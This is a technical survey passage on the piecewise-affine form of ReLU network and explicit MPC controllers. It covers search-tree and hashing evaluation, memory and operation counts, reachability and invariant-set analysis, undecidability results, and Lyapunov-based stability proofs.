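The algorithm starts by splitting at x1 = 0 or x2 = 0, and every path in the resulting tree has at most three tests. No tree can have a lower worst case than three tests, because two tests can distinguish only four laws.

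The unfolded tree for this controller is just as shallow, but an unfolded tree can be deeper than a search tree. Take a network with one input and seven hidden neurons that switch at x = 1, 2, …, 7, in that order. The unfolded tree tests the neurons in the same order, so it needs only one test for an input below 1 but all seven for an input above 7. A search tree starts at 4, continues at 2 or 6, and finds any of the eight regions in three tests.

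Reordering the neurons would fix this example. In a deeper network, however, the unfolded tree's tests can be reordered only within a layer, because the second layer's tests depend on the states of the first layer's neurons.

### When a hyperplane cuts a region

The unfolded tree never cuts a final region in two, because it uses each neuron's boundary only where the neuron switches. A search tree extends that boundary across the whole current branch, so it can cut regions where the neuron doesn't switch. In the table above, for example, the line x1 + x2 = 1 cuts the region where x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≤ 0.

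If the test cuts a region, that region goes into both branches and ends up in at least two leaves. The controller's output stays the same because these leaves store the same law. But the tree needs more memory, and it may get deeper because the test no longer halves the number of candidates.

Suppose the larger branch always keeps two-thirds of the regions instead of half. The depth is then about 1.7·log2(R) for R regions, or 17 tests for 1,000 regions. This is still fast, but if every path were that long, the tree would have 2^17 = 131,072 leaves. Whenever each test removes at least a fixed share of the regions, the depth grows logarithmically with R and the number of nodes grows polynomially.

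Cuts also complicate the construction, because a hyperplane may cut a region but miss the part of it that belongs to the current branch. Tøndel and colleagues prove that the lists from step 1 can be wrong only for regions that the hyperplane cuts, so the algorithm needs to recheck only those, solving two linear programs for each.

### Measured search trees

Tøndel and colleagues tested the method on two explicit control laws, one with four states and 213 regions, and the other, a vehicle traction controller, with five states. For the first law, they also compared their tree with a method by Borrelli and colleagues that scans the pieces of the optimal cost function instead of the region boundaries. That method depends on properties of the cost function, so it does not apply to PWA functions in general.

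| Law | Method | Operations, worst case | Numbers stored | Pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 regions | Linear scan | 20,668 | 9,740 | – |
| 213 regions | Borrelli and colleagues | 3,489 | 1,065 | – |
| 213 regions | Search tree | 116 | 1,615 | 2,945 |
| Traction control | Linear scan | 68,834 | 34,776 | – |
| Traction control | Search tree | 156 | 1,350 | 2,277 |

The first tree is 12 tests deep, while a perfectly balanced tree over 213 regions would be eight deep. Each test uses three pointers, one to its hyperplane and two to its branches, and each leaf uses one, to its law. The 2,945 pointers therefore correspond to 737 leaves, more than three times the number of regions.

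The tree has more leaves than the list has entries, but it stores fewer numbers because it keeps each hyperplane and each law only once and refers to them by pointer. This saves less storage in a network's tree, since its regions rarely share a law.

Silva and Silvestre (2026) built a much larger search tree in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*. Their control law, which steers a spacecraft towards a docking point, has six states, three inputs and 131,131 regions. The tree is at most 21 tests deep, only three more than a perfectly balanced tree with one leaf per region. Each evaluation takes at most 291 operations. On a desktop computer, evaluations took 86 nanoseconds on average and less than 300 at worst.

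They report a memory requirement of 10.5 MB. This is almost exactly what 131,131 laws of 21 numbers occupy in single precision, so the figure appears to leave out the tests. Storing a separate hyperplane for each test would add about 4 MB, or more if the tree has extra leaves. The total should still fit in the 32 MB of working memory on the small satellite computer they consider.

The contents of each leaf can affect memory use more than the number of leaves. For a standard version of the same controller, with 122,498 regions, storing only the first planned input instead of the whole sequence reduced memory use from 500 MB to 9.85 MB.

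### Do fewer operations mean less time?

Aytekin compared two toy networks with their unfolded trees after removing unreachable leaves. One is the earlier network for y = x², and the other separates two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane.

| | Numbers stored | Comparisons | Multiplications and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x², network | 13 | 4 | 16 |
| y = x², tree | 14 | 2.6 | 2 |
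| Crescents, network | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Crescents, tree | 39 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

The counts for the trees are averages because some paths are shorter than others. With one input, a test only compares x with a threshold, so the first tree needs arithmetic only for the final law. For the crescents, the tree's count of 8.2 seems too low because it assumes two operations per test, while a weighted sum of two inputs takes two multiplications and at least one addition. Including these operations raises the count to between 12 and 16, still fewer than the network's 25.

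Aytekin attributes the saving to the size of the vectors. Each test in the tree uses the original input, while each neuron in a later layer uses the previous layer's output, which is usually much longer. The tree loses this advantage when the input is long and the layers are narrow.

These counts do not include the time spent following branches. A forward pass runs the same sequence of multiplications for every state, which suits processors that perform several at once. In a tree, the processor must finish one test before it knows which numbers to load for the next. On a simple microcontroller that computes one product at a time, the number of operations predicts the running time much better.

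Chang and colleagues found that their unfolded trees took longer to run when the network had more layers. This is expected, since each layer adds neurons that a path may have to test. A deployed controller could skip the sigmoid in the trees' nodes. The same trees made verification faster, and the advantage grew with the number of layers, so the best form for verifying a controller need not be the best for running it.

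Memory figures from conversion programs can also overstate what a deployed tree needs. In the program by Monke and colleagues, each node stores its activation pattern, a full weight matrix and the training samples that passed through it. A deployed tree needs only one hyperplane and a few pointers per node, so it would use much less memory.

### Truncated trees and hashing

Building the search tree can take too long for large partitions. Bayat, Johansen and Jalali (2011), in *Flexible Piecewise Function Evaluation Methods With Application to Explicit Model Predictive Control*, point out that step 1 requires solving two linear programs for every pair of a region and a hyperplane. The network with 1,000 regions could have about 2,000 different hyperplanes, so it would need four million linear programs. If the corners of the regions are known, Tøndel and colleagues suggest checking signs at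 the corners instead of solving linear programs.

Bayat and colleagues also observe that a full search tree is often faster than the application requires. They design a truncated tree to fit the time available, measured in processor clock cycles. They stop extending a branch as soon as a linear scan of its remaining regions fits into that time.

If the processor has time for 40 inequality tests per control step, the tree in the 1,000-region example can stop after seven levels. Seven well-balanced tests leave at most eight regions. Scanning seven of them takes about 28 more tests, and if none contains the state, the state must be in the eighth. The total is about 35 tests, and the tree has 127 tests to store instead of 999.

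The scan still needs the regions' inequalities, which take up memory. Bayat and colleagues avoid storing them by replacing the scan with a lattice form of the few laws that remain in each branch.

They also test single state variables against thresholds, which needs no multiplications. The output is still exact, even at diagonal boundaries, because the scan or the lattice form determines it.

Hashing replaces the tree with lookup tables. One version divides the range of each state variable into equal intervals and stores a list of the regions that overlap each interval. The processor computes the interval for each variable directly, finds the regions that appear in all the corresponding lists, and scans those. Finer intervals leave fewer regions to scan but use more memory. According to Bayat and colleagues, hashing also works for partitions whose regions overlap or whose laws jump at the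 boundaries.

The search can also start in the region that contained the previous state. This reduces the average time but not necessarily the worst-case time, because a disturbance or a new target can move the state many regions away in one step.

### Which form suits an embedded controller?

If a forward pass is fast enough for the time available, the network is usually the best form to deploy. It takes the same number of operations for every state and needs little memory. An engineer can still use the list of regions or the unfolded tree to verify the network.

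A search tree is worth building when the forward pass is too slow and there is enough memory for the regions. Its depth sets an upper limit on the number of operations. A truncated tree suits a controller with some time to spare, or one whose partition is too large for the full construction. The unfolded tree is a reasonable choice if it was already built for verification and its longest path meets the deadline, since it has no extra leaves.

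A linear scan may be enough for a few dozen regions. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) describes a motor-speed controller with four states and 13 regions that runs a linear scan on an inexpensive microcontroller.

Explicit MPC has no network to evaluate unless someone trains one, so the alternative to a search tree is to solve the optimisation problem at every step. The time this takes varies and may exceed the deadline. A search tree can therefore justify the memory it uses even when speed matters little. For example, the spacecraft controller with 131,131 regions has 61 seconds between steps, and Silva and Silvestre estimate that its onboard processor would need at most tens of microseconds to search the tree.

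## How does the explicit form help prove safety?

Once the controller is a list of regions with affine laws, one step of the closed loop turns each polyhedron of states into another polyhedron. A program can compute these polyhedra exactly to follow a set of starting states for a fixed number of steps, or it can look for a set of states that no trajectory leaves. Finding such a set proves safety for all time. The number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and no algorithm can decide every safety question that has no time limit.

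### The closed loop as a switched affine system

On region R_i, the controller returns u = K_i x + c_i. Substituting this into the linear plant x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) gives

x(k+1) = (A + B K_i) x(k) + B c_i whenever x(k) lies in R_i.

The regions stay the same, and only the laws change. For example, take the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) and the saturated MPC law from earlier, which returns −x/2 between −2 and 2 and stays at 1 or −1 outside. The closed loop has three modes:

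| Region | Next state |
|---|---|
| x ≤ −2 | x + 1 |
| −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x/2 |
| x ≥ 2 | x − 1 |

If the plant is also piecewise affine, each overlap between a controller region and a plant region is a mode with its own law. Ten controller regions and four plant regions give up to 40 modes.

If the plant x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) is nonlinear, the controller's explicit form is still exact, but f(x, K_i x + c_i) is no longer affine. One remedy is to enclose the nonlinear terms between linear functions. A safety proof then covers the original plant, but the computed sets are larger than the true ones. Another remedy is to train a ReLU network to imitate the plant, as Vincent and Schwager do for the taxiing aircraft. The analysis is then exact for the learned model, but a proof about the real aircraft also needs a bound on the model's error.

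### Following a set of states forward

We compute the reachable set after one step by intersecting the current set with each region, applying that region's law to the part inside it, and collecting the results. Suppose the example's state starts anywhere between 1 and 5. The part from 1 to 2 moves to the interval from 0.5 to 1, and the part from 2 to 5 moves to the interval from 1 to 4. After one step, the state is therefore between 0.5 and 4.

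The explicit law keeps each state paired with the control input it produces. For states x between −1 and 1, the controller returns inputs u between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that used only these two ranges would calculate that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. With the explicit law, x + u simplifies to x/2, which gives the correct range of −0.5 to 0.5, a third as wide.

In this example the pieces join into one interval. With more state variables, the union is usually not convex, so the program has to keep the pieces as separate polyhedra, and the next step may split each of them again. The motor-speed controller in the previous section has only 13 regions, but a closed loop with 13 regions has up to 13^10 (about 138 billion) region sequences over ten steps.

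Usually, most conceivable sequences never occur. The three-mode example has 59,049 conceivable sequences over ten steps. Starting between 1 and 5, it follows only four of them, apart from ties at the boundaries, because the state can spend at most three steps above 2 before it enters the middle region and stays there. The van der Pol model with 248 regions for a single step has 33,946 over ten steps, compared with nearly 10^24 conceivable sequences.

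Along any one sequence, the state at every step is an affine function of the starting state, so if a piece of the reachable set touches the forbidden set, a linear program can find a starting state that leads there. The resulting trajectory is a real violation, at least when the plant model is exact.

One way to stop the growth is to replace the pieces with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, 2018) tested this on a plant with two state variables that alternates between two linear modes, using a controller with four hidden neurons. With one polytope per step, they proved that the state avoids a forbidden square for five steps. Over ten steps, the enlarged set overlapped the square, so the result was inconclusive, although none of 400 simulated trajectories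 entered the square.

### Working backwards from a target

Backward reachability finds all states that lead into a given set. If the target is the polyhedron of states y with H y ≤ h, the states in R_i that reach it in one step satisfy

H ((A + B K_i) x + B c_i) ≤ h

together with the inequalities of R_i. The program only has to multiply matrices. The forward direction can be harder, because when A + B K_i has no inverse, finding the inequalities of the image takes a projection, which is an expensive operation on polyhedra.

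This calculation works back from the forbidden set to find every unsafe starting state. The number of pieces can grow as fast as in the forward direction, because one target polyhedron may have a preimage in every region.

Each time Vincent and Schwager's marching algorithm completes a region, it also computes either the region's image, for forward analysis, or the part of the region that leads to the target, for backward analysis. To cover several time steps, they chain copies of the closed-loop network and run the algorithm on the combined network.

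They also found that the march can skip many regions if the closed-loop map is continuous and has a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the march can start inside the preimage and stop wherever it leaves the preimage. In the van der Pol example, it visited only 2,735 of the 33,946 regions this way.

A list of regions makes it easy to test whether the map has a continuous inverse. It does if, for each r from 1 to the number of states, the top-left r × r blocks of all the regions' matrices have nonzero determinants with the same sign. Vincent and Schwager were surprised that several of their networks passed this test without being trained to.

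### Sets that trajectories never leave

A set is invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Finding an invariant set that contains all starting states and no forbidden ones proves that the system is safe for all time. Checking a candidate set requires analyzing only one step of the closed loop.

For a convex, bounded set S, the program intersects S with each region and checks that the corners of every part land in S. The other points then also land in S, because an affine map sends a point between the corners to a point between their images. In the three-mode example, the interval from −5 to 5 splits into parts with corners at −5, −2, 2 and 5. These corners move to −4, −1, 1 and 4, so the interval is invariant.

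Finding a candidate is harder. One method starts with a small invariant set and grows it backwards. If S is invariant, the set of states that enter S in one step contains S and is also invariant. In the example, the interval from −1 to 1 grows to −2 to 2, then −3 to 3, and so on. The program can stop at any stage with a valid result, although here it would take infinitely many steps to cover the whole line.

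Vincent and Schwager use the explicit form to find regions of attraction. They first look for equilibria by solving x = (A + B K_i) x + B c_i for each region and keeping the solutions that lie inside that region. An equilibrium is stable if all eigenvalues of A + B K_i have magnitude below one. Around a stable equilibrium, they place a small invariant polyhedron that fits within the region, then work backwards in time to find the states that reach it.

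The taxiing aircraft's closed loop had two stable equilibria and one unstable one. After 51 backward steps, the two regions of attraction consisted of 13,805 polyhedra. To keep the calculation manageable, Vincent and Schwager computed one step at a time instead of chaining networks, and merged polyhedra after every step.

The other method starts with all permitted states and repeatedly removes those that leave the set in the next step. If no more states need to be removed, the remaining set is the largest invariant set of permitted states. An intermediate set does not prove safety, unlike in the method that grows a set, because it may still contain states that leave later.

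Vincent and Schwager applied this method to their learned pendulum model, using the Matlab toolbox MPT3. There was no fixed controller, so the calculation kept every state from which some permitted motor torque could hold the pendulum in the set. It finished after 61 steps and ten hours. The model's 217 regions led to 958 polyhedra in three separate groups, which a single convex set could not have represented. From states in the middle group, the motor can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. From states in the other two, it cannot bring the pendulum back upright but can stop it from passing through the bottom.

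### Checking only the boundary

In continuous time, a trajectory cannot leave a set without crossing its boundary. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) uses this fact for linear plants whose state changes at the rate A x + B N(x), where N is the network. By Nagumo's theorem, a polytope is invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point points inwards or along the boundary.

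Where a face of the polytope meets a controller region, the outward velocity is an affine function of the state, so its largest value occurs at a corner. Checking these corners is therefore necessary and sufficient. Forbidden polytopes inside the set need the same check with the sign reversed. Before processing the later layers, the algorithm can discard regions that don't touch any of these boundaries.

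For a mobile robot with two states, going from two layers of 16 neurons to two layers of 256 increased the number of regions from 125 to 1,835 and the time from 28 seconds to 76 minutes. Jouret and colleagues also varied the number of states, using wagons connected by springs and dampers and a network with 16 hidden neurons:

| States | Regions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 6 |
| 4 | 253 | 62 |
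| 6 | 1,937 | 384 |
| 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 |

These times are for a complete check, not a successful safety proof. The set tested for the wagons includes states where a wagon is at its outer limit and still moving outwards, so no controller could make the set invariant.

The boundary test also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. A digital controller holds its output constant between samples, and the state in a discrete-time model can jump across a boundary in one step. For such a model, the verifier has to check every region that overlaps the set.

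### Passing the model to hybrid-system tools

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with switches between modes. An engineer can describe a closed loop as a hybrid system by making each region a mode. The region's inequalities define when the system is in that mode, and the matrix A + B K_i and offset B c_i define how it moves there. The analysis tool does not need to support neural networks, which is why MPT3 could work with the pendulum model. If the plant moves in continuous time under a digital controller, the model also needs a clock so that the control input can change only at the sampling times.

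It helps to first find which modes can follow which. Mode j can follow mode i only if some state in R_i moves into R_j, and one linear program can test this. If each of 13 regions leads to at most two others, at most 13·2^9 = 6,656 sequences remain over ten steps, instead of 138 billion. If no path in the graph of these transitions connects the starting regions to a region that contains forbidden states, the system is safe for all time.

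The graph can include paths that no trajectory follows, because the states that enter R_j from R_i may differ from those that go on to a third region. A path to a forbidden region therefore calls for a closer check but does not prove that the system can reach that region.

For some systems with one state variable, an algorithm can decide whether a given starting point ever reaches a given target. Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine (2023) show this in *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* for systems where the graph's only loops lead from a region directly back to itself. The three-mode example has such a graph, since a trajectory that leaves an outer region never returns to it.

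These tools may not be able to handle large models. According to Vincent and Schwager, researchers had previously tested methods for finding regions of attraction on PWA systems with about a thousand regions, while the taxiing aircraft system has more than 93,000.

### A network against its equivalent tree

Chang and colleagues measured how much an exact tree speeds up verification by running the same solver on the network and the tree. In MountainCar, the car starts at rest between positions −0.11 and −0.1 and must reach 0.5 within T steps. In CartPole, the cart and pole start at rest, with the cart's position and the pole's angle both between −0.1 and 0. After T steps, the pole must be within π/15 radians (12 degrees) of upright, though it may tilt further before then.

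The first method writes all T steps into one large formula, which describes a trajectory that starts in the given set and misses the goal. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula. If there are none, the property holds. The solver has to handle logical choices as well as arithmetic, a task known as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT).

The formula contains T copies of the controller. In the example with one hidden neuron and three actions, each copy of the network needs an extra variable z for the neuron's output, with the conditions that z is at least 0, at least x1, and equal to one of them. Further conditions derive the action from z. The tree needs only conditions that link the action directly to whether x1 is above or below 0.001, so it has one fewer variable and one fewer case distinction per time step.

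The second method finds a box that contains every state the system can reach after one or two steps, then starts again from that box. The formula now contains at most two copies of the controller, but each box also includes states the system cannot reach, and these errors accumulate. They can be serious for a controller that chooses among actions, because if a box extends slightly across a boundary between two actions, the next box has to cover the results of both.

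| Task and method | Network | Equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, all steps at once | over 60,000 s beyond 38 steps | over 60,000 s beyond 64 steps |
| CartPole, all steps at once | over 60,000 s beyond 10 steps | over 60,000 s beyond 10 steps |
| MountainCar, in stages, 200 steps | – | up to 21 times faster than the network |
| CartPole, in stages, 25 steps | – | up to twice as fast as the network |

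The MountainCar network in the first row has a single hidden neuron, and its tree has three leaves. Even for this small controller, the solver needed more than 16 hours once the horizon was long enough. Using the tree extended the feasible horizon by about two-thirds, but solving time still grew with each additional step.

Working in stages made much larger controllers feasible, including a MountainCar network with two layers of 32 neurons. The tree's advantage grew with depth, presumably because its tests always use the original state. The smaller gain for CartPole may be due to its plant, which has four states and more complicated equations that converting the controller does not simplify.

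These tests use an approximate plant model. MountainCar's slope adds a cosine term to the equations, and Chang and colleagues enclose this term between two straight lines. Where the cosine curves downwards, a chord bounds it from below and a tangent from above.

These results support using the tree instead of giving the network's equations to a general solver. They do not show that the tree beats specialised network verifiers, because Chang and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The tasks are also small, with at most four state variables and, for MountainCar, a starting interval only 0.01 wide.

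### Questions that no conversion can settle

An algorithm can always decide whether a closed loop with known rational coefficients reaches a forbidden polyhedron within a fixed number of steps, because the state can pass through only finitely many sequences of regions and a linear program can check each one. But *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proved that this problem is NP-complete even for continuous PWA maps with two state variables. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in polynomial time.

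Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, because a PWA map can simulate any computer program. For example, if a computer's memory holds the bits 0, 1, 1, we can encode them as a base-4 fraction by writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. This gives 0.133 in base 4, or 0.484375 in decimal. The number lies between 1/4 and 1/2, which shows that the first bit is 0. If the first bit were 1, the number would lie between 3/4 and 1. To remove the first bit, the map multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 0.9375, or 0.33 in base 4.

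Two numbers can store the program's memory, one for each side of the current position. Reading a bit means finding which region contains the current state, and moving along the memory means applying that region's affine function. Whether the state ever reaches a certain region then amounts to whether the program ever stops, which Turing proved undecidable.

Moore showed in 1990 that it is undecidable whether a point in the plane ever reaches the origin under a PWA map (*Undecidable problems*, 2012). Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved a similar result for bounded regions of the plane in 1994. For maps with one state variable, Ghahremani and colleagues described the problem as open in 2023, even when the map has only two intervals. They solved the two-interval case for maps that never send two points to the same place.

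Stability is undecidable too. Blondel and colleagues proved this for continuous PWA maps with three states, and for systems of the form x(k+1) = sat(D x(k)), where sat limits every entry to the range from −1 to 1. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, transferred the second result to ReLU controllers with the identity

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

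A network with one hidden layer can therefore produce any of these systems when A = 0 and B is the identity matrix. So no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant and ReLU controller, whether all trajectories converge stably to the origin. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) proves the same for linear MPC, even with a horizon of one step.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, showed that very narrow networks are enough. They study x(k+1) = N(x(k)), where N has four inputs and at most four neurons per layer. Its depth depends on the program it imitates. The difficulty of deciding whether some starting state reaches a target depends on the time limit:

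| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T, written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

The way T is written matters because complexity theory measures time relative to the length of the input. A limit of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

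Earlier constructions of this kind worked only for starting points that encode a valid memory, but a verifier usually starts from a box of points, almost none of which encode one. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth number as a flag. It starts at zero, becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and stays positive from then on. The target includes only states where the flag is still zero.

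None of this prevents a proof for a particular controller. A suitable invariant set proves safety for all time, however the engineer found it. But a program that searches for such a set may run forever without an answer. The networks in these proofs also differ from most controllers because every move along the memory multiplies small differences between states by four. Bournez and colleagues expect verification to be easier when the network never increases distances between states, but leave this as an open problem.

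## How is stability proved from the extracted pieces?

No algorithm can decide stability for every PWA closed loop, but an engineer can often prove it for a particular one by finding a Lyapunov function. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. With the extracted pieces, these conditions become a finite list of inequalities. The length of the list and the chance of satisfying it depend on the form chosen for V.

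### The Lyapunov conditions

Let the equilibrium be the origin, and write f(x) for the state that follows x. In some region of interest around the origin, V must satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x) for every other x.

The largest set of the form V(x) ≤ a that fits inside the region of interest is an inner estimate of the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts in this set stays there, because V keeps decreasing, and converges to the origin.

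For the three-mode example from the previous section, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. In the middle region, each step halves x, so V drops to a quarter of its value. In the right region, each step subtracts 1, so V falls by x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1, which is at least 3 because x ≥ 2. The left region is symmetric, so every trajectory converges to zero. The proof depends on the region boundaries, because applying the right-hand law at x = 0.2 would raise V from 0.04 to 0.64.

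### One quadratic function for all pieces

With several states, the simplest candidate is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Suppose every piece is linear, so that f(x) = M_i x on region i, with M_i = A + B K_i. The strictest test ignores the regions and requires that

P − M_iᵀ P M_i

has only positive eigenvalues for every i. These conditions are linear in the entries of P, so a semidefinite programming solver can search for a suitable matrix. There is one condition per region. If they all hold, V falls whichever matrix applies at each step, which proves stability under any switching between the pieces.

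García Soto and Prabhakar use the simplest choice, the identity matrix for P. V is then the squared distance from the origin, and the test requires every M_i to have a norm below 1. The norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Their controller is the bias-free network used earlier to illustrate composition, and their plant has

```
A = [ −0.17  0.17 ]      B = [ 0.2    0.32 ]
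    [  0.41  0.71 ]          [ 0.66  −0.5  ]
```

They report that all the norms are below 1 without listing them. Recomputing the five different closed-loop matrices gives:

| Neurons that are on | Rows of A + B K | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| both hidden, both output | (0.185, 0.060), (0.100, −0.044) | 0.21 |
| both hidden, second output | (0.135, 0.251), (−0.066, 0.584) | 0.64 |
| second hidden, second output | (0.023, 0.363), (0.109, 0.409) | 0.56 |
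| first hidden, both output | (0.062, −0.062), (0.632, 0.488) | 0.80 |
| none | (−0.17, 0.17), (0.41, 0.71) | 0.82 |

The largest norm is about 0.82, in the region where the control input is zero. The distance from the origin therefore shrinks by at least 17% per step, and at most about 2% of it remains after 20 steps. This holds for any sequence of the five matrices, including sequences the regions would never produce.

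The last row also shows that this is an easy case. With no control, the closed-loop matrix is A itself, so the plant would converge without a controller.

Most controllers would fail the test, partly because ordinary distance is a poor measure of progress. A cart that passes through its target position at speed will be further away one step later, even if the controller is about to stop it. Similarly, the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) is stable because both its eigenvalues are 0.5, but its norm is 1.21. A different P solves this problem. For this matrix, V = x1² + 16·x2² falls at every step.

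No choice of P works if one of the matrices is unstable. Input limits create such a matrix when the plant is unstable without control, because K is zero wherever the controller's output stays at a limit, and the closed-loop matrix there is A. Every test that ignores the regions then fails. Even the three-mode example fails, because its outer laws have slope 1 and the test requires a slope below 1.

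### Limiting each condition to its region

The S-procedure lets us require a quadratic inequality only inside a region. We append a 1 to the state, z = (x, 1), so that constant terms fit into the matrices, and write the region's inequalities as E z ≥ 0. For any matrix U without negative entries, (E z)ᵀ U (E z) is then non-negative inside the region, because it is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. If the decrease in V minus this term is positive everywhere, the decrease must be positive inside the region.

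In the three-mode example, the decrease on the right is 2x − 1 = 2(x − 2) + 3. Subtracting the term 2(x − 2), which is non-negative where x ≥ 2, leaves 3, so the decrease is at least 3 there.

As long as all regions share one P, this still takes only one condition per region. If no single quadratic function works, each region can have its own matrix P_i, so that V(x) = zᵀ P_i z on region i. The decrease then depends on the region where the state starts and the region where it lands. For each possible move from region i to region j, a solver has to find P_i, P_j and U_ij such that

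P_i − M_iᵀ P_j M_i − E_ijᵀ U_ij E_ij

has no negative eigenvalues, with a small margin to make the decrease strict. Here M_i acts on z, and E_ij contains the inequalities of region i together with those that send the next state into region j. A similar condition keeps V positive on each region.

The number of moves can be very large. The largest network that García Soto and Prabhakar converted has 12,787 regions, which form about 163.5 million ordered pairs. Testing every pair with a one-millisecond linear program would take 45 hours. Most regions probably lead to only a few others, but even with ten successors each, 128,000 matrix inequalities would remain. The solver has to handle them together because neighbouring inequalities share the matrices P_i.

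The method is also conservative because the S-procedure gives only a sufficient condition, so the search can fail even when a suitable V exists (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*). Still, Robinson (2019), in *On the Piecewise Affine Representation of Neural Networks*, extracted the pieces of a small network and used the Lyapunov method for PWA systems to prove a simple system stable.

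### Piecewise-affine Lyapunov functions

V can also be affine on each region, V(x) = p_iᵀ x + q_i. The decrease is then also affine in x, so on a bounded region it only has to be positive at the corners. *Replacing K-infinity Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design* (2025) assumes bounded regions so that it can describe each by its corners. Once the corners are known, every condition is linear in the unknowns p_i and q_i, so a linear program can find them.

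Farkas' lemma gives an equivalent test that does not need the corners. The inequality gᵀx + h ≤ 0 holds throughout a non-empty region E x + e ≥ 0 exactly when there are non-negative multipliers ν with

Eᵀν + g = 0 and eᵀν + h ≤ 0.

Nothing is lost in this step, unlike in the S-procedure.

The drawback is that V may need many more pieces than the controller. V's level sets have flat sides, and each step must map such a set into its own interior. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by some angle and shrinks it by 1%. A regular polygon needs at least 23 sides to work for every angle, whereas a quadratic V can use a circle.

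In discrete time, a piecewise-affine V requires the same list of moves as a piecewise-quadratic one. In continuous time it does not. If the state changes at the rate A_i x + a_i and V is continuous, the only condition for a decrease on region i is

p_iᵀ (A_i x + a_i) < 0,

which involves no other region.

### The pieces at the equilibrium

The regions that contain or touch the equilibrium at the origin need separate treatment. V does not decrease at the origin, and its decrease is arbitrarily small nearby. A numerical solver that minimizes the decrease over one of these regions will therefore always return a point at or near the origin, where the decrease is zero to within numerical tolerance.

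A piecewise-affine V also requires splitting any region that contains the origin in its interior. Without the split, V(0) = 0 would force V(x) = pᵀx on that region, which is negative on one side. In the three-mode example, V = |x| is a valid Lyapunov function, but it bends at zero, so the middle piece must be split in two.

If a single piece of the closed loop surrounds the origin, its eigenvalues settle whether the origin is locally stable. They are not enough when several pieces meet there. Take the plant

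x1(k+1) = u(k) − 0.9·x2(k), x2(k+1) = x1(k)

with the two-neuron controller u = 1.8·ReLU(−x1) − 0.5·ReLU(x1). It has two linear pieces, which meet along x1 = 0. In both, the eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix have magnitude 0.95, so each piece would be stable if it applied everywhere. But starting from (0, 1), the state moves to (−0.9, 0), then to (1.62, −0.9), then to (0, 1.62). After three steps it is back on the same half-line, 62% further out, and it keeps growing.

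A proof for such a system needs one V that covers all the pieces around the origin. *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that a ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If both V and the closed loop have this property, showing that V decreases on the surface of one box around the origin proves that it decreases everywhere.

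### Lyapunov functions that are networks themselves

In *Stability analysis and controller synthesis using single-hidden-layer ReLU neural networks*, Samanipour and Poonawala use the fact that a piecewise-affine V can be written as a ReLU network. They study continuous-time systems whose dynamics are a network with one hidden layer, and they give V the same form. Together, the hidden neurons of the two networks divide the state space into regions where both networks are affine. Two linear programs per region are enough to check a given V. One finds the smallest value of V and the other finds its largest rate of change. V has no single gradient on a boundary between regions, but the checks in the adjoining regions cover every gradient that matters.

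To find a V, they fix its hidden neurons and use Farkas' lemma to turn all the conditions into one convex optimisation over the output weights. Extra variables measure how much each region violates its condition. If any violation remains, they add neurons whose boundaries cut through the violating regions and solve again. V includes as many independent boundaries through the origin as there are state variables, to keep the origin out of every region's interior.

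| System | States | Regions | Enumeration (s) | Computation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit MPC law | 2 | 356 | 27.0 | 75.2 |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 492 | 3.9 | 17.8 |
| Spring and mass with a saturated PID controller | 3 | 926 | 2.2 | 29.9 |
| Two-mode system | 4 | 160 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Pendulum, controller found together with V | 2 | 904 | 11.4 | 208.1 |

The first four results prove convergence to the equilibrium, except the vehicle result, which proves convergence to a small box around it. The last result proves only that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it. The vehicle result applies to a 50-neuron model of the closed loop, not to the original equations. In the first example, MPT3 computed the control law for a discrete-time model, but the proof assumes the controller reacts continuously, so it does not cover a digital controller.

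Samanipour and Poonawala say that their check of a candidate V is faster than mixed-integer programming because there are far fewer regions than combinations of on and off neurons. They are right about the count, but a mixed-integer solver also skips most combinations, and their experiments include no timed comparison. They say their method can handle hundreds of regions, but not thousands. The search for V may also never finish. For example, it keeps adding neurons forever for a frictionless oscillator, which never comes to rest.

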